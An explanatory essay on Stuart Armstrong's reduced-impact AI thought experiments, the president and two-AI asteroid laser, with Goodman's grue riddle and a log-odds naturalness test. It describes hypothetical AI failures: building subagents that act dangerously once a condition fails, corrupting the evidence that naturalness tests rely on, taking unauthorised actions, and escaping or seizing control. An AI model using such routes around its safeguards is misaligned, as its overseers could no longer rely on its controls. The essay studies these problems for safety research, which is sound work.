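# Armstrong's president and asteroid examples: why safe AI behaviour may not extend to new situations

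## Background: reduced-impact AI and Goodman's "grue"

In 2015 Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published two thought experiments about AI safety on the web forum LessWrong. In both, designers are confident that an AI behaves well while some condition holds, and they want it to keep behaving well when the condition fails. They cannot simply write good behaviour into the AI's goal, because they cannot define it. In one example the condition is the death of a US president, who may turn out to have survived. In the other, two AIs must aim one laser at an asteroid, and the designers can vouch for each AI only while the other is off.

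Armstrong called the good behaviour "niceness" and deliberately left the term undefined. In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015), he explained that it was a lightly disguised stand-in for "reduced impact", an idea he was developing at the time.

### Reduced-impact AI

A reduced-impact AI pursues a goal but pays a penalty for changing the world much. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from goals that sound harmless: make paperclips, filter the spam from this account, cure this person's cancer. A weak AI would go about these in the expected way. A very powerful one could filter spam by shutting down the internet, or remove the cancer by destroying every cell in the patient's body. The usual remedy is to add safety clauses to the goal, and the list of clauses has to grow with the AI's power. Armstrong and Levinstein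 wanted to skip the list and limit change in general. They give the AI this utility function, the quantity it tries to make as large as possible:

U = u − μR

Here u measures success at the goal, R measures impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. Armstrong and Levinstein cap u because, if it counted paperclips without limit, a big enough factory would outweigh any penalty. They also want the AI to be able to get close to the cap by modest means, so that it would gain little from drastic action.

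Armstrong and Levinstein measure the AI's impact against the world in which nobody ever successfully switched it on. For the comparison to make mathematical sense, there must be some chance of that happening, so they would send the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas that very occasionally blocks it. The chance can be tiny, because a conditional probability does not depend on how likely the condition is. They would also seal the AI in a box so that people outside cannot tell whether it is running, since that news alone would make the two worlds differ. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) use a similar baseline in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, drawing the line between helpful and harmful at the value people would get if they deployed no agent. However, they compare how good the two worlds are, while Armstrong and Levinstein compare how different they are.

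Difference is hard to measure because, strictly speaking, any action changes everything: it shifts atoms, and the effects compound. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to count this as high impact, since many other small things could have swung the result and the AI could not have foreseen it.

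One of their solutions is to describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables: the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io, the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two worlds that agree on all the variables count as the same. This is "coarse-graining". The penalty is then the largest gap, over all these coarse-grained states, between the state's probability with the AI on and its probability with the AI off:

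R = max over w of | P(V_w given on) − P(V_w given off) |

where V_w is the list of values that the variables take in world w. To take a toy case, suppose the only variable is whether the Shanghai exchange closes up or down on a certain day. If the AI puts the chance of a rise at 52% with itself on and 51% with itself off, R is 0.01. If it plans to seize the exchange and force a rise, R is 0.49. The variables need not matter in themselves. An AI that already ruled the world could set them all to whatever values it liked, and the hope is that it cannot get that far without disturbing many of them on the way.

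Taken literally, the formula has two weaknesses. The difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the penalty can be large only if μ is large. And with billions of variables, each single state is extremely improbable, so an AI that threw the world into some unpredictable new condition might barely change the probability of any one state, and would score close to zero. Adding up the differences over all states would detect the change. Armstrong and Levinstein do allow for variants of the maximum.

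### Why the dial is hard to set, and why success disappoints

Armstrong and Levinstein think it is unsafe to choose μ in the obvious way, by starting very high, where the AI does nothing, and lowering it until the AI does something useful. The AI might do nothing through a million small reductions, then become dangerous at the next one without ever being useful.

That can happen if, to use invented numbers, doing nothing scores u = 0 and R = 0, a modest action scores u = 0.5 and R = 0.6, and a drastic action scores u = 1 and R = 1. While μ is above 1, both actions score below zero overall, so the AI does nothing. Once μ falls below 1, the AI takes the drastic action. No value of μ makes it choose the modest one. Now suppose the modest action scores u = 0.95 and R = 0.1. The AI then chooses it over a wide range of μ, from about 0.06 to 9.5. The ceiling on u is meant to make the second case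 the normal one, but the person adjusting μ does not know which case applies.

There may be no safe setting. If people notice that the AI has done anything, they will report and discuss it, and the discussion may affect economic policy or the development of later AIs. An AI that could foresee these effects would have to count them as impact.

Even if the dial works, it produces an AI that changes very little, and people would most want a powerful AI for tasks that change a lot. In *High impact from low impact* (2015), the first asteroid post, Armstrong pointed out that a reduced-impact AI asked to aim a laser at an incoming asteroid would have a reason to refuse, because saving the planet is a large effect. One way around this is to exempt the AI's output from the penalty, but Armstrong said this felt like cheating, and it leaves the output as dangerous as before. He tried to avoid the exemption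 with the two-AI laser.

Researchers are still working out how much weight to give the penalty. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) raise the weight after a harmful action and lower it after harmless ones. They prove that the long-run rate of harm settles at or below a chosen target, but because the method learns from failures, it suits only failures people can tolerate. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained language-model agents with penalties for specific forbidden actions and found that a penalty without any reward for the task reduced task success to zero in every run. Agents in use have no such restraint. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks, eleven models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs.

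### Goodman's new riddle of induction

Armstrong and Levinstein consider extending a reduced-impact AI's good behaviour to a situation that the guarantee does not cover, in order to get more out of the AI. Let X be the event that a second AI is on. The first AI is guaranteed to have reduced impact only when X does not hold. It might form general concepts from that case, such as "don't take over the world", and build a subagent (another agent that acts for it) to follow them when X holds too.

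But the concept "if not-X, nothing happens; if X, a nuclear war starts" also describes reduced impact accurately, given not-X. It looks like two unrelated rules joined together, but Armstrong and Levinstein found no easy way to exclude all such concepts. They referred readers to a puzzle that the American philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955.

Every emerald examined so far is green, which seems a good reason to expect the next one to be green. Goodman introduced the word "grue" for an emerald that is green and examined before a certain future time, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. By the same reasoning, the next one should be grue, but after the chosen time that means blue, so the same evidence and form of argument lead to opposite predictions.

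The riddle also arises with probabilities, because spreading belief evenly over the possibilities can lead to different predictions depending on the words used to describe them. Neth (2026), in *Gruesome predictions*, shows this with two emeralds. If an observer gives equal probability to "both green", "both blue" and "one of each", seeing that the first emerald is green raises the chance that the second is green from 1/2 to 2/3, so the observer learns from experience in the ordinary way. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and comes first or blue and comes second, and "bleen" if it is blue and comes first or green and comes second. If the observer instead gives equal probability to "both grue", "both bleen" and "one of each", seeing a green first emerald lowers the chance that the second is green from 1/2 to 1/3.

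Most people's first reaction is that grue is a cheat because its definition contains an "or". Goodman's reply works just as well in the version Armstrong used, which drops the business about who examined what. For Armstrong an object is grue if it is green when X holds and blue when X fails, so a grue object really does change colour. Bleen is the reverse. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen as basic words could define the familiar colours from them:

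| Word | When X holds | When X fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grue | green | blue |
| Bleen | blue | green |
| Green | grue | bleen |
| Blue | bleen | grue |

To that speaker, "green" is the word whose definition contains the suspicious "or". The form of a definition depends on which words are treated as basic, so it cannot settle which concepts are artificial. This matters for the nuclear-war rule because the results of a filter that simply rejected disjunctive definitions would depend entirely on the vocabulary the AI used to state them.

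### Natural relative to what?

A common philosophical response, set out in the course notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, is to allow induction only over properties that are in some sense natural. Armstrong agreed, but argued that whether a property is natural depends on the universe, and in particular on the evidence available in it.

Armstrong's main illustration is a planet with one large blue sun, which rises and sets, and several small green suns, which never set. Let X be the condition that the blue sun is down. Emeralds there always look green and sapphires always look blue. Diamonds look green when X holds and blue when it doesn't, so they are grue, and the word is useful in everyday life. The inhabitants can even tell that a stone is grue without seeing its present colour or knowing the time, since a scratch test for hardness will identify a diamond. Grue on this planet is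 roughly what people on Earth call white, a tendency to reflect both blue and green light. (A reader objected that turquoise would be grue there too, and Armstrong agreed that grue would cover a collection of colours.) Bleen is still a silly word on this planet, but the reverse is true on a second planet with a large green sun and small blue ones, where bleen is useful and grue is silly.

On Earth, by contrast, a person can learn an object's colour in a lit basement without knowing the hour, and can learn the hour from a clock without seeing the object. Because grue combines colour and time, which people usually learn about separately, it is hard to think of a situation in which someone is fairly sure that a thing is "currently grue" but has no idea of either its colour or the time.

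Armstrong's other example is energy, which is among the most useful quantities in physics even though its definition sounds more contrived than that of grue. It adds up a term for an object's height, another for the square of its speed, one for its temperature and some complicated ones for its composition. If the height term were replaced with one that varies as the inverse cube, the total would be useless, at least in a universe with three dimensions of space. So a long and messy definition is poor evidence that a concept is artificial.

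One commenter thought Armstrong had emphasised the wrong thing and that what matters is simplicity, in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description). On this view, simplicity depends on the agent, so an agent with a lamp inside it that changed colour from time to time would find grue and bleen the simplest terms. Armstrong replied to a similar suggestion only by saying that he had another mathematical definition he wanted to try.

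The two positions are closer than they look, since the lamp works by altering the evidence that reaches the agent. But they differ in what the designers of a safe AI must do. If what matters is how simple a concept is for the agent, the designers need to know how the AI represents the world, which is hard when the AI is cleverer than they are. On Armstrong's view, they can choose a body of expected evidence and check how a concept behaves under it. The weakness of this approach is that a powerful AI can change what evidence is available. Armstrong raised this problem himself, noting that someone could hide every object in a box, smash the clocks and install "bleen detectors" everywhere, after which bleen would be easy to observe and blue would not.

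### The order of the 2015 posts

Armstrong published the asteroid example before the president example, according to the dates in his index, *New(ish) AI control ideas* (2015). The two-AI laser appeared on 17 April 2015. On 28 April, *High impact from low impact, continued* (2015) pointed out a flaw in it, which was that either AI could build a robot that was safe only while the other AI was off. Armstrong then moved to a simpler case with the same difficulty, the president problem. He asked readers for help with it on 8 June, and on 10 June he published a post on six fixes that fail. Three more posts followed on 6 July. The first dealt with grue, the second, *Grue, Bleen, and natural categories* (2015), turned the point about evidence into a numerical measure of naturalness, and the third applied that measure to the asteroid example. Armstrong and Levinstein's paper is dated 2015 and describes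 this line of research as still under way. Armstrong announced the write-up on the AI Alignment Forum in May 2017.

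## The president who did not die: six failed fixes and a proposed test

In *Help needed: nice AIs and presidential deaths* (2015), Armstrong asked readers to suppose that the US president may or may not die of natural causes on the coming 1 April. Programmers have somehow built an AI that will be nice if the president dies that day, which is X in this example. If the president lives, nobody knows what the AI will do, and it may be dangerous. Armstrong wanted to know whether anyone could extend the AI's niceness to the case where the president survives, without first solving the whole problem of what niceness is.

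Armstrong wanted an event of middling size, "neither a butterfly wing nor an asteroid impact", and a public one, because that ruled out a trick he used elsewhere. In several of his other designs, the event is a freak disturbance of a signal passing through gas, as with the start signal for a reduced-impact AI. The designers make the AI's utility constant in every world where the disturbance does not happen. Nothing the AI does in those worlds affects its score, so it acts as if the disturbance had happened, while correctly believing that it almost certainly has not. The trick requires a precise description of the disturbance, which is feasible for a stretch of wire. When a reader suggested a miracle that turns the vice president into a copy of the president, Armstrong replied that he had deliberately picked a case where the miracle was extremely hard to define.

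### Why niceness does not carry over by itself

The first of Armstrong's six failed fixes is to do nothing and hope. To show what could go wrong, he supposed that the vice president is harmless in that office but would start a nuclear war on becoming president. An AI with the rule "if the vice president ever becomes president, launch a coup" is then nice whether or not the president dies, since it prevents a war if the president dies and does nothing otherwise. An AI with the rule "launch a coup on the 2nd of April" does the same thing if the president dies, but launches a pointless coup if the president lives. The programmers' guarantee covers only the world where the president dies. Both rules lead to the same behaviour in that world, so the programmers cannot use the guarantee to work out which rule the AI has.

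One reader thought this was easy to fix by having the program check whether the president is dead and cancel the coup if not. That check would prevent the coup, but Armstrong had invented the coup only as an illustration, and programmers can patch only the problems they know about. Another reader suggested asking the AI what advice it would get from a counterpart living in a world where the president had died. But the counterpart's goal is to act nicely in its own world, and it may be unable to tell what would be nice in any other.

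The second fix is to stop the AI from using X. If it cannot tell whether the president is dead, it cannot behave well in one case and badly in the other. This fails because the AI can infer the death from other evidence, such as news reports or a combination of events that would almost never occur together if the president had lived.

### Making the AI act as if the president had died

The third fix gives the AI an unshakeable belief that the president died. Since the AI will always believe this, it should stay nice. But the president keeps turning up alive, so the AI has to conclude that a conspiracy is hiding the death. Each time it investigates and finds nothing, it must suppose that the conspiracy is larger and more powerful. If it saw proof of survival that the laws of physics made impossible to fake, it would start to doubt the laws of physics. It might then act in ways that would be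 nice if these beliefs were true but are very dangerous in the real world.

Armstrong was already wary of giving AIs false beliefs. In *Utility vs Probability* (2015), he proposed changing what the AI wants instead, and showed that this has the same effect on its behaviour provided it cannot influence X. For example, suppose an AI gives X a probability of 1/3 and is offered a gamble that gains 3 units of utility if X holds and loses 2 if it doesn't. The gamble loses 1/3 of a unit on average, so the AI declines. If the programmers double the odds of X in its beliefs, from 1:2 to 1:1, the gamble gains 1/2 on average and the AI accepts. If they leave its beliefs alone and double the utility of every outcome in which X holds, the gamble gains 2/3 on average and the AI again accepts. The average utilities under the two methods differ by a factor that is the same for every choice, so the AI chooses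 the same way under both.

A commenter asked why, in that case, one method should be dangerous and the other safe. Armstrong admitted he really thought so because all the false-belief proposals he had heard seemed to fail. He later added that changing one probability requires adjusting many related ones, while changing the utility keeps everything consistent automatically. The commenter replied that doubling the probability of every world in which X holds is also consistent, and amounts to observing evidence for X. The commenter seems to be right, because under Armstrong's own equation an AI that cared only about worlds where the president had died would hunt for the conspiracy just as the deluded AI does.

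In April 2016 Armstrong reconsidered how strange such an AI would be in the long run. He imagined an agent that gives zero probability to the assassination of President Kennedy. If it had been in charge of security in Dallas, it would have sent the Secret Service agents home. Immediately after the shooting, it would have decided that the films were fakes and the body was a double's. But as its investigations kept failing to expose a conspiracy, it would come to expect the next piece of evidence to favour the assassination too, since a conspiracy this thorough would presumably stay thorough. If it investigated enough, it would eventually find a miracle more likely than a perfect conspiracy: Lee Harvey Oswald missed, and the president's head exploded at the same moment from unrelated natural causes. From then on, its predictions about the future would be almost the same as everybody else's.

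So the third fix might produce less madness than Armstrong first thought, at least in an AI that investigates thoroughly, but it would not make the AI safer. The AI would believe that the president had died but that everything else looked as if the president had lived, and it would plan for that world. The programmers' confidence came from the ordinary consequences of a president's death, such as a new president taking office, and that world would lack them. Armstrong noted that this is bad news for anyone who hopes to control an agent permanently with a false fact.

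Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, suggested the fourth fix. His AI keeps accurate models of the world and updates them normally, but just before it makes a prediction, an edit replaces not-X with X in each model. The AI therefore doesn't need a conspiracy to explain what it sees. However, a small edit to a model can greatly change the world it describes. If nuclear war is certain once the vice president takes over, the edited models all describe a wasteland. The AI then collects data in a peaceful world and acts on that data as if it were in the wasteland.

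Armstrong imagined the AI at a flower show, where someone mentions that roses grow badly in southern Quebec. The AI concludes that it must write to the Third God-Emperor of America, who does not exist, about misreported harvests in the Quebec Anglican Protectorate. He also imagined both AIs in Paris, assuming that the war would have destroyed it. The AI with the false belief thinks that someone has hidden the crater and put up fake buildings. Dewey's AI sees an intact barracks and digs under the "rubble" to see whether any of the barracks is left.

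### Restricting the AI to downstream variables

The last two fixes leave the AI's beliefs unchanged but limit what it may base its behaviour on. Both use a Bayes net, a diagram with arrows showing which variables directly influence others. X is at the top, above variables it affects, such as "warmongering president", "nuclear war" and "flower show".

The fifth fix lets the AI's decisions depend on these lower variables but never on X itself. Since the AI is nice given X, it should decide just as nicely when the same lower variables turn up without X. The fix fails because the AI can decide, without consulting X, to build a subagent that does consult X. The subagent finds out whether the president died, then does one thing if so and something else, which could be anything, if not.

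The sixth fix therefore restricts the AI's values by requiring it to score possible worlds only by their lower variables. Building a subagent no longer gets round the restriction, because the AI has to judge the subagent's results by the same variables. Armstrong thought this was safe if the variables are sensible, as "nuclear war" is, but nothing in the diagram excludes a variable that means "nuclear war if X, peace if not-X", where X is the president dying. An AI that tries to keep this variable false will prevent nuclear war if the president dies and prevent peace if the president lives. As long as the president is dead, nobody can distinguish it from an AI that simply wants to avoid nuclear war.

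This is Goodman's grue problem, with war and peace in place of green and blue. It left Armstrong with the narrower problem of distinguishing variables like "nuclear war" from variables with X hidden inside them.

### Could anyone tell whether niceness had been extended?

A reader of *Help needed: nice AIs and presidential deaths* objected that the problem is ill-posed, because extending an AI's niceness means modifying the AI, and the puzzle does not specify which modifications count. Armstrong replied that he was trying to work this out, and that the challenge was to do it without defining niceness. The reader said this missed the point, because even if the programmers might manage without a definition, the people judging a proposed answer would need one to recognise whether it was correct. Armstrong thought it was possible to extend niceness without knowing what that means in this sense,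 and said he was working on a solution. The reader granted that someone might do it without knowing, but asked how they would find out that they had succeeded. The reader added that even a complete definition of niceness would not settle what counts as extending it.

Another reader doubted that the AI must have any general tendency towards safe behaviour that could extend to new situations. The AI might be nice given X by coincidence, because the starting conditions happened to suit the program, like a pencil balanced on its tip.

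Three months earlier, in *New(ish) AI control ideas*, Armstrong had sounded more like his critics. He wrote that designers should never just expect a system to behave nicely, and should define "nicely" and put it in by hand. His new approach partly answers this objection, because it sets a condition on the variables in the AI's goal that people can check without knowing what niceness is. People can also recognise some failures, such as the coup, without a definition. But they cannot confirm success. They would have to rely on the argument that the goal is safe given X and its variables mean the same thing whether or not X holds, so it should remain safe without X. The reader's last question still applies to that final step.

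### Measuring whether a variable contains X

*Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* informally describes a natural category as one whose definition does not mention X. "Nuclear war" is natural, but "nuclear war XOR X" is not. (XOR means that exactly one of the two is true, so this category covers war without X and X without war.) But using different vocabulary can add X to a definition or remove it, so Armstrong wanted a test based on how people learn about a variable. He judged naturalness only relative to a particular X, which is enough here because the designers know which X they are worried about.

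Let Z be a variable that is either true or false. Together with X it gives four possible states: both true, both false, only X true, and only Z true. Armstrong gives each state a weight equal to the logarithm of its probability. Only the differences between weights matter, so he can make them add up to zero, which leaves three independent ways for them to change. New evidence adds to or subtracts from the weights. Evidence about X alone raises the weights of both states in which X is true and lowers the other two, and evidence about Z alone does the same for Z. Both kinds are harmless. The third kind of change raises the weights of "both true" and "both false" and lowers those of the two mixed states, or the reverse. It corresponds to learning whether X and Z match without learning anything about either of them separately, which is how people would learn about a variable like grue.

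To rule out the third kind of change, Armstrong adds the weights of the two matching states and subtracts the weights of the two mixed ones. With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and E for the evidence, the result is

log [ P(X∧Z|E) / P(X∧¬Z|E) ] − log [ P(¬X∧Z|E) / P(¬X∧¬Z|E) ]

If Z is natural, this quantity stays the same whatever the evidence is. The naturalness measure is this quantity's variance over all possible evidence, so a perfect score is zero.

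Statisticians call this quantity the log odds ratio. It is the log odds of Z given X, minus the log odds of Z given not-X. It stays constant if each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of Z by the same factor whether the president died or lived. A satellite photograph of missiles in flight raises the probability of war in either case, but it raises the probability of "war XOR X" if the president lived and lowers it if the president died.

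Suppose, for example, that the president's death and a war are independent events, each with probability 0.5. A report then arrives that moves the probability of war to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chance, and carries no information about the president.

| Variable and report | Log odds given X | Log odds given not-X | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| War, probability moves to 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0 |
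| War, probability moves to 0.1 | −2.20 | −2.20 | 0 |
| War XOR X, war moves to 0.9 | −2.20 | 2.20 | −4.39 |
| War XOR X, war moves to 0.1 | 2.20 | −2.20 | 4.39 |

For "war" the difference is 0 both times, so the variance is 0. For "war XOR X" the difference is −4.39 or 4.39, so the variance is about 19.3. Replacing "war XOR X" with its opposite, "war if X, peace if not-X", or swapping X and not-X only reverses the signs, so the variance stays the same. The test therefore works equally well whether an AI is nice given X or nice given not-X.

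Z can score zero and still depend on X. Suppose the vice president is again a warmonger, so that the probability of war is 0.9 if the president died and 0.1 if not. The log odds ratio is then 4.39 before any evidence comes in. Suppose also that the satellite photograph is ten times as likely to appear if there is a war. The photograph raises the probability that the president died from 0.5 to about 0.83, since war is now a sign of the death, but the log odds ratio is still 4.39, so "war" remains a natural category. The test should allow this, because an AI that could use only variables unrelated to the president would have few to use. But a variable that tracks X very closely can also score well, so the test could accept the news reports that defeated the second fix. Armstrong later dealt with such variables by adding a limit on their swing.

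The method extends to variables with more than two values. If Z could be peace, conventional war or nuclear war, the method has two log odds ratios to hold constant, one for each neighbouring pair of values. Armstrong suggested using the largest variance as the score.

### Almost natural categories

In practice no variable will score exactly zero, because somebody will always produce evidence that raises the score. In Armstrong's example, someone writes that either an object is green and the sun has not yet set, or both statements are false. Anyone who gives this any credence has learned something about whether colour and time match, so the variance for "green" is no longer zero. The designers must therefore accept low scores as well as zero, and Armstrong saw no principled way to set the cutoff.

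A simple cut-off on variance would allow mixtures. In the worked example, a variable could equal "war" 99% of the time and "war XOR X" the other 1%, with a hidden random draw deciding which. Its definition would still contain X, but its variance would be about 0.007, compared with 19.3 for "war XOR X" alone, so almost any cut-off would allow it.

Armstrong's answer was to reject a variable if some other variable has a lower score overall and agrees with it either whenever X holds or whenever X fails. (Armstrong states the rule separately for each of the four combinations of X and Z.) The 99% mixture fails this test. When the president lives, "war" and "war XOR X" are the same, so the mixture is identical to plain "war", which has a score of zero.

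Armstrong wanted the rule to exclude variables made by combining more natural ones, but he was not certain that his definition did so. He warned in *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* that if the requirements against such combinations fail, nothing guarantees that niceness will extend, and the AI's behaviour can become undefined. He thought the AI would at least not be actively optimising for a bad outcome, but accepted that the result could still be dangerous.

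### When the AI can change the evidence

Because the score depends on the expected evidence, a bad variable can pass the test when that evidence is poor. Suppose the only expected evidence is a reading from a radiation sensor. A variable that means "nuclear war if X, reactor accident if not-X" could then score close to zero, since a high reading might raise the odds of a war and of an accident by about the same factor. The comparison rule would not help, because plain "nuclear war" would score no better. Richer evidence, such as a photograph of the missiles, would distinguish the two variables.

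A powerful AI could also make the evidence worse, as Armstrong's *Green emeralds, grue diamonds* (2015) illustrated with smashed clocks and bleen detectors. In the worked example, suppose the AI hides all news of the president and of any war, and installs detectors that report only whether "war XOR X" is true. If a detector's report moves the probability of "war XOR X" to 0.9 or 0.1 and carries no information about X alone, the two scores swap. "War XOR X" now has a variance of 0, and "war" has a variance of 19.3.

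When Armstrong applied the test to the asteroid, he tried to prevent this by fixing the evidence in advance. He made E a theoretical process, such as a random sampling of space at the moment the AIs are switched on, which they cannot physically affect. An AI could still fill the world with strange detectors, but that would not change any variable's score. But the test then measures naturalness by the evidence available at the start, and if an AI later changes the world, the evidence available to people may be very different.

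## The asteroid and the laser: large effects from two reduced-impact AIs

Armstrong developed the test for natural categories partly to fix one of his earlier designs. In that design, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can destroy it if someone supplies the correct x- and y-coordinates. A single reduced-impact AI would have a reason to withhold them, so in April 2015 Armstrong proposed using two AIs, one for each coordinate. Armstrong and Levinstein later called these AIs Alice and Bob (not to be confused with the election candidates in their breakfast example).

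Alice supplies the x-coordinate for aiming the laser and Bob supplies the y-coordinate. Each has reduced impact, assuming the other is off. If Alice is off, the laser will miss without a correct x-coordinate, so a correct y-coordinate from Bob changes almost nothing, and Bob can give it with little penalty. The same argument applies to Alice. The designers then switch both on, and the laser hits the asteroid. They are still protected against other large effects. Bob has a reason not to hide something dangerous in its answer, or escape and take over the world, because either would have a large effect even with Alice off.

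An asteroid suits this method because the answer has two halves, each useless without the other. A reader showed how to split the answer to a yes-or-no question in the same way. The designers pick a second, unimportant question that the AIs can answer and people can't, and whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. Bob answers that question, and Alice says whether the two questions have the same answer. People learn nothing about the important question from either reply alone, but they can work out its answer from both. Armstrong called this an interesting generalisation and said the next step was to let the AIs interact more with the world.

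### Caring about a world without believing in it

Bob does not have to believe that Alice is off. Suppose Bob correctly puts the chance of that at one in a million. As in Armstrong's designs that rely on a disturbed signal, the designers give Bob the same fixed score, c, in every world where Alice is on, so its expected score is

0.999999 × c + 0.000001 × (expected value of u − μR if Alice is off)

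Bob's choice of coordinate affects only the second term. A millionth is a tiny weight, but it applies equally to every option and leaves their order unchanged. Bob therefore does whatever would be best if Alice were off, while knowing that Alice is almost certainly on. (This assumes that Bob cannot influence whether Alice is on.)

The design doesn't require anyone to tell Bob anything false, and Bob could read the whole plan without changing its answer. Some readers still took it for an attempt to fool the AIs. One sarcastically congratulated Armstrong on outsmarting an AI, and argued that it would surely suspect a trick and might give the wrong coordinate.

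The difference between caring and believing matters less once Bob can look around. If Bob is a robot and sees Alice at work, the only worlds that affect its decisions are those in which Alice is somehow switched off despite appearances. Armstrong and Levinstein expected such robots to invent complicated explanations for what they saw and stop behaving like reduced-impact laser aimers. The AI that hunts for a conspiracy when the president turns up alive has the same problem. So the April design suits only AIs that output a number and never learn much about each other.

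### Objections to the April design

One reader asked why the designers should tell Bob about Alice instead of just asking it for a coordinate. The reason seems to be that Bob would then have to consider how people will use the coordinate. If they are likely to have the other coordinate, a correct answer saves the planet and counts as high impact. The condition about Alice excludes the cases where people get the x-coordinate from Alice, but the same reader pointed out that they might get it some other way while Alice is off, and Bob has to give that some probability.

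Another reader thought the second coordinate was redundant, since designers who can make an AI act as if something false were true don't need it. Armstrong replied that he was trying to avoid defining hard concepts. "Deflect the asteroid without undue impact on the world" is hard to define. Reduced impact seemed easier to define, and a false belief much easier, and the laser example combines those two.

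A more damaging objection was that the asteroid hits in the worlds Bob cares about, so any harm that would have come later never happens there. A reader imagined an AI that runs a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware and, to keep its impact low, recruits only investors who won't want their money back before the asteroid arrives. In the real world the laser works, the investors survive and lose their savings, and the AI has its hardware. The condition that excludes the benefit of a correct coordinate from Bob's penalty also excludes any harm that the asteroid would have cut short. Armstrong's July version assumes that the asteroid might miss anyway, so the penalty counts some of this harm.

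Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, commented under Stuart Armstrong's 2017 announcement of the paper. She argued that if people have a formal mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can build a safe mathematical oracle (a system that only answers questions) to solve the problem. But if they want the AI to work out the physics by itself, she argued, "correct x coordinate" may be a dangerous goal, because the AI could achieve it through some unintended influence on the world. Someone replied that the asteroid was only an example of two AIs minimising their impact in an interesting way, not an attempt to find a way to deflect asteroids.

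That reply addresses only the oracle part of Kosoy's comment. The laser misses in every world that Bob cares about, so Bob's designers cannot define a correct coordinate as one that leads to a hit. They have to define it by a formal model, in which case an oracle would be enough, or by something in the physical world that Bob might interfere with. The impact penalty should discourage gross interference, such as moving the asteroid, but this requires the penalty to be reliable.

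### A robot that is safe only while the other AI is off

Armstrong identified what he called a critical flaw. Bob can satisfy its goal by announcing the y-coordinate, but it can also build a robot that announces the y-coordinate if Alice is off and does something else if Alice is on. Both plans get the same score, because the score doesn't depend on what happens when Alice is on. Alice will actually be on, and in that case nothing in Bob's goal favours a safe robot over a dangerous one.

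Armstrong saw some reason for hope. Bob cannot foresee everything the robot will encounter, so to keep the robot's impact low while Alice is off, Bob probably has to make it safe in a fairly general way. If the robot then behaves the same whether Alice is on or off, it should be safe in both cases.

Armstrong first proposed ensuring this with a kind of secrecy test. A hypothetical superintelligent observer reads Bob's output and knows that Bob assumes some event has not happened, but doesn't know which event. If the observer could work out from the output that the event is "Alice is on", Bob has built Alice into its plans. Armstrong suggested adding this test to Bob's utility function, alongside the task and the impact penalty. By July he had replaced it with restrictions on the variables that a robot's goals may refer to.

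### The July version

In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, the AIs no longer output coordinates. Each writes the goals of a robot, which wanders about, sees things and interacts with them before physically aiming its half of the laser. The two robots can see each other. From Bob's side, X is the event that Alice is on, and the designers can vouch for Bob only given not-X. Armstrong set four requirements:

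1. Bob wants the correct y-coordinate to be output.
2. If Alice is off, Bob has a strong motive to keep its impact low.
3. Bob must write the robot's goals in terms of variables that are natural categories and whose swing between X and not-X is limited.
4. The evidence used to judge naturalness is fixed in advance, so that Bob cannot affect it.

The third requirement limits swing because no guarantee of niceness is perfect. Nobody can check every case, so at best the designers will have an AI that is nice in the situations likely to arise while Alice is off. It may still fail in strange and very rare combinations of circumstances. If switching Alice on makes one of those combinations common, the guarantee gives little protection.

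Armstrong therefore proposed that, for every combination of values the variables can take, the probability with Alice on should be between 1/100 and 100 times the probability with Alice off. If the robot would behave badly in one case in a million with Alice off, it would then do so in at most one case in 10,000 with Alice on. If the original failure rate were one in a hundred, the limit would allow the robot to behave badly every time. Armstrong also excluded variables that can be broken down into natural parts whose probabilities change more, since a variable that changes little could otherwise hide one that changes a lot.

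The laser has to fit within the same limit. Armstrong assumed that it isn't perfectly effective and that correct aiming cuts the chance of an impact by a factor of about 10. That sounds well within a limit of 100, but the limit also applies to the chance that the asteroid misses:

| Chance of impact, Alice off | Chance of impact, Alice on | Change in chance of a miss | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
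| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 to 0.91, a factor of 9.1 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 0.099 | 0.01 to 0.901, a factor of about 90 | Yes |
| 0.999 | 0.0999 | 0.001 to 0.9001, a factor of about 900 | No |

With a laser of this strength, the design stays within the limit only if the asteroid has at least a roughly 0.9% chance of missing by itself. Armstrong said that the asteroid was not certain to hit, and these figures show that the design depends on that uncertainty. A laser that cut the chance of impact more than a hundredfold would also break the limit. The design therefore can't be used with an asteroid that is almost certain to hit or a laser that almost always works, which is a drawback for a method meant to produce large effects.

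The limit also means that the goals of Bob's robot cannot refer to Alice's robot. The chance of seeing another robot wander around aiming the x-coordinate is minuscule if Alice is off and close to 1 if Alice is on, and these probabilities differ by a factor of far more than 100. Bob's robot can see Alice's robot and know what it is, but has no reason to act differently because of it. This improves on the April design, in which a robot would have to explain the other one away.

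### What readers found wrong with it

A reader called Slider noticed that the post contradicted itself. Armstrong first wrote that, with Alice off, Bob would want low impact so strongly that Bob would not want the correct y-coordinate output, but then wrote that Bob would build a robot to aim y correctly. Armstrong agreed that this was a mistake. He had meant that Bob would not want a correct y-coordinate if the correct x-coordinate were also there, and he deleted the sentence because the accurate version was too complicated.

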